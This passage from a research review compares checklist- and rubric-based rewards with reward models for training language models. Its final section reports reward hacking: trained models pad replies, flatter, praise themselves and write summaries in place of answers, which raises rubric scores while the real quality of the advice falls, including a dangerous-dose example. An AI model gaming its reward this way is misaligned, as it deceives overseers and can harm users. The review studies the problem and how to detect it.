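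*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) used criteria written by people and reports that training models on expert rubrics, with modest amounts of data, improved their performance on other tasks.

### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, did include reward models in their comparison. They took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. For each instruction, smaller models wrote replies of varying quality, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote a weighted checklist of the ways a reply could fail. Checklists made this way worked better than those written from the instruction alone.

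Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they wanted to improve, then wrote two replies to each instruction. The larger model scored both replies from 0 to 100 on every checklist item, averaging 25 attempts for each score. A small program helped with items that software can check, such as whether a reply contains a certain word. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and used DPO to train the model towards the reply with the higher weighted average. For the reward models, they did the same with the reward in place of the checklist score.

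| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Same judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

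Only the checklists improved the model on all five tests. They did best on the first three, which measure how well a reply meets specific requirements. Skywork did better on the last two, which compare whole replies to more general requests, though its lead on AlpacaEval shrinks from 8.6 points to 4.4 after correcting for length. The paper's title is therefore too general, because checklists were better than these reward models for teaching the model to follow detailed instructions, but not for teaching it what makes a reply preferable overall.

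The most useful comparison here is with the same judge without a checklist, because the judging model and its instructions were nearly the same. Adding the checklist raised the InFoBench score from 76.1 to 84.1. In one example, a user wants "Hello how are you doing?" in Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. When asked whether the text was in Spanish and was an accurate translation, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

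A good score on existing pairs of replies didn't guarantee good training. On RewardBench, the checklists picked the better reply less often than ArmoRM in three of four categories. They were especially weak on safety, where they scored 71.4% to ArmoRM's 90.5%. Viswanathan and colleagues say they didn't design the method to replace safety training.

No person wrote checklist items or judged replies for this training. Scoring replies against the checklists took about four days on eight high-end processors, so even a method without annotators can require a lot of computing.

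### Criteria inferred from rankings

Many companies already have large collections of rankings, and a model may be able to infer the criteria behind them. Criteria written for each question might also keep a reward model from rewarding politeness even where it doesn't matter, a problem that *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes in ordinary reward models.

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a prompt with a preferred reply and a rejected one, and asked it what distinguished them. The model wrote a rubric of hard rules taken from the prompt, such as a limit on length, and principles, such as using original expressions. The same model then judged the pair with the rubric, and the researchers dropped the rubric if the model didn't choose the preferred reply. A judge that ignored the rubric and guessed between the two replies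 would still let about half of the rubrics through.

The researchers used the surviving rubrics to train two models. One writes criteria from the prompt alone, so it works for new questions, and the other uses the criteria to choose a reply. In one test case, a user asked for a character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other reward models chose a reply that broke this limit. The rubric made the limit a hard rule, which led to the right choice.

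Rubric-ARM, from many of the same researchers, doesn't use the filter. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, alternate between training the judge and training the rubric writer, keeping the other model fixed. The judge gets a point for each choice that matches the preference label, plus a reward for addressing every criterion. The writer gets a point whenever its rubric leads the judge to the right choice. Training the judge first gave an average of 74.8 across ten test scores, compared with 72.4 when the writer was trained first, probably because a poor judge's choices don't reliably show which rubrics are useful.

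Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, tested whether rubrics help two judges on pairs in which the worse reply has the better style. Rubrics that the underlying models wrote for themselves made little difference on average. But on 300 pairs with both a good and a bad rubric, one judge was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with the good one and 49.3% with the bad one. GPT-5 had labelled the rubrics good or bad, partly by whether they separated the preferred reply from the rejected one, so some of that difference follows from how "good" was defined.

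Their method measures the effect of each rubric by the judge's margin:

margin = log P(preferred reply) − log P(rejected reply)

Suppose a judge without a rubric gives the preferred reply a 60% probability, a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises this to 80% has a margin of 1.39 and counts as helpful. One that lowers it to 30% has a margin of −0.85 and counts as misleading. One that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the judge still makes the right choice. For each pair, the researchers generated 16 rubrics and kept the most helpful and the most misleading. They trained a writer to produce helpful rubrics, and a judge to classify each rubric as helpful or misleading before using it. If the judge classifies a rubric as misleading, the system judges the pair again without it.

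The table compares each method with a reward model of similar size that reasons in writing before it chooses but has no rubric.

| Method and test | Without a rubric | With inferred criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast and filter, average of ten scores | 61.7 | 70.1 |
| Training in turn, average of the same ten | 61.7 | 74.8 |
| Training in turn, creative and other writing | 59.8 | 63.2 |
| Helpful and misleading rubrics, Tulu3-8B, average of four tests | 55.0 | 58.3 |
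| Helpful and misleading rubrics, Qwen3-8B, average of four tests | 74.7 | 78.5 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because both reward models learned from the same 5,000 pairs. The gain there is three or four points. It takes 2.5 times as much computing, but Kawabata and Sugawara still found an advantage of two to three points on RewardBench when they gave the ordinary model the same amount. In the first three rows, the reward models had different training data, which may account for part of the gap. None of the models in the third row had trained on judging writing, and the lead there is 3.4 points rather than 13.1. The tests differ in difficulty, so the two leads aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the benefit is limited to cases similar to the training data.

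Language models trained with these rewards also improved. When Xu and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with them, its average on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval rose from 41.0 to 51.7. The average reached 43.2 with ArmoRM, 47.9 with Skywork, and 48.6 with Liu and colleagues' rubrics.

Like value profiles, inferred criteria are easy to read but contain no new information from people. If most raters had chosen the antibiotic reply for the man with a cold, "offers a medicine the patient can take" would have passed the filter, and "explains why antibiotics won't help" would have failed it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may reflect biases in the data. Much of the data used to infer criteria also didn't come from people. Reward models ranked the science and medical replies in *OpenRubrics*, and the pairs in *C2* come from UltraFeedback, where an AI model supplied the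 labels.

### Scores that rise while answers get worse

A reward can be accurate on ordinary replies and still fail when engineers train a model to maximise it. If they generate a few replies and keep the one with the highest score, it will usually be a good one. If they generate a million, the highest score is more likely to belong to a reply that the reward model overrates. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for this, which Gao and colleagues found for reward models trained on preferences:

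true quality = d₀ + d₁√K − d₂K, where K = d₃ × log n

Here n is the number of replies to choose from, and the other constants depend on the reward model. If d₀ is 0, d₁ and d₃ are 1, and d₂ is 0.25, quality peaks at K = 4, or about 55 replies, and returns to its starting level at K = 16, or about nine million replies. Training by trial and error also improves quality at first and then harms it. DPO does the same, and quality sometimes starts to fall before the first pass through the data is complete.

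*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that collecting new human feedback and retraining the reward model slows this decline, but helps less each time. It also reports that reward models that reason before choosing do better on held-out pairs than those that don't, but often do worse once a language model is trained against them.

Written criteria have the same weakness. In early experiments, the model trained by Viswanathan and colleagues sometimes wrote an overview of a reply instead of the reply itself, so they added a criterion to every checklist requiring a direct answer without irrelevant information. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the common ways that models exploit rubrics. Flattery and wordiness are also known problems with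 reward models trained on rankings.

According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models can exploit either the judge's mistakes or gaps in the rubric, and a better judge fixes only the mistakes. A reply that meets all three positive criteria in the doctor's rubric for a cold scores 10 out of 10 even if it also gives a dangerous dose of paracetamol, because no criterion mentions the dose. In the paper's tests, strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's replies, but judges of the same class without the rubric preferred the untrained model's.

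The fall in quality can be large. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), replies from a small model, Qwen3-4B, covered more of the rubric after training, but their appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, as assessed by a judge using physician-written criteria held back from training. The paper attributes this to summing the points, since a reply that mentions everything collects points for each item, whether or not the result is good advice. In medicine and dialogue, combining the points differently while keeping the same criteria changed where the collapse occurred.

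*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that the standard score doesn't reveal this decline, so the HealthBench gains that Gunjal and colleagues report in *Rubrics as Rewards* don't rule it out. They also found that a judge's single mark worked better overall than a fixed weighted sum, which they call brittle, and this hints at the same problem. They didn't compare their models' replies without using a rubric, so we can't tell whether appropriateness fell there too.

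Engineers can detect some of this during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks the model every 20 steps on questions unlike the training ones, scoring each reply with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different family. If the training judge increasingly accepts criteria that the stronger one rejects, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. But both judges use the same rubric, so this check can miss faults that the rubric leaves out, which comparing whole replies without the rubric can catch. The judges in those comparisons were also models, so it is still untested whether people would prefer the untrained model's replies too.

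Two recent methods try to prevent the problem. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the model never trains on quite the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins. In the cold example, random removal can't help with the paracetamol dose, because the rubric never included it. A repair would help only if a person or a model wrote a reply with the wrong dose and found that it still scored 10 out of 10.
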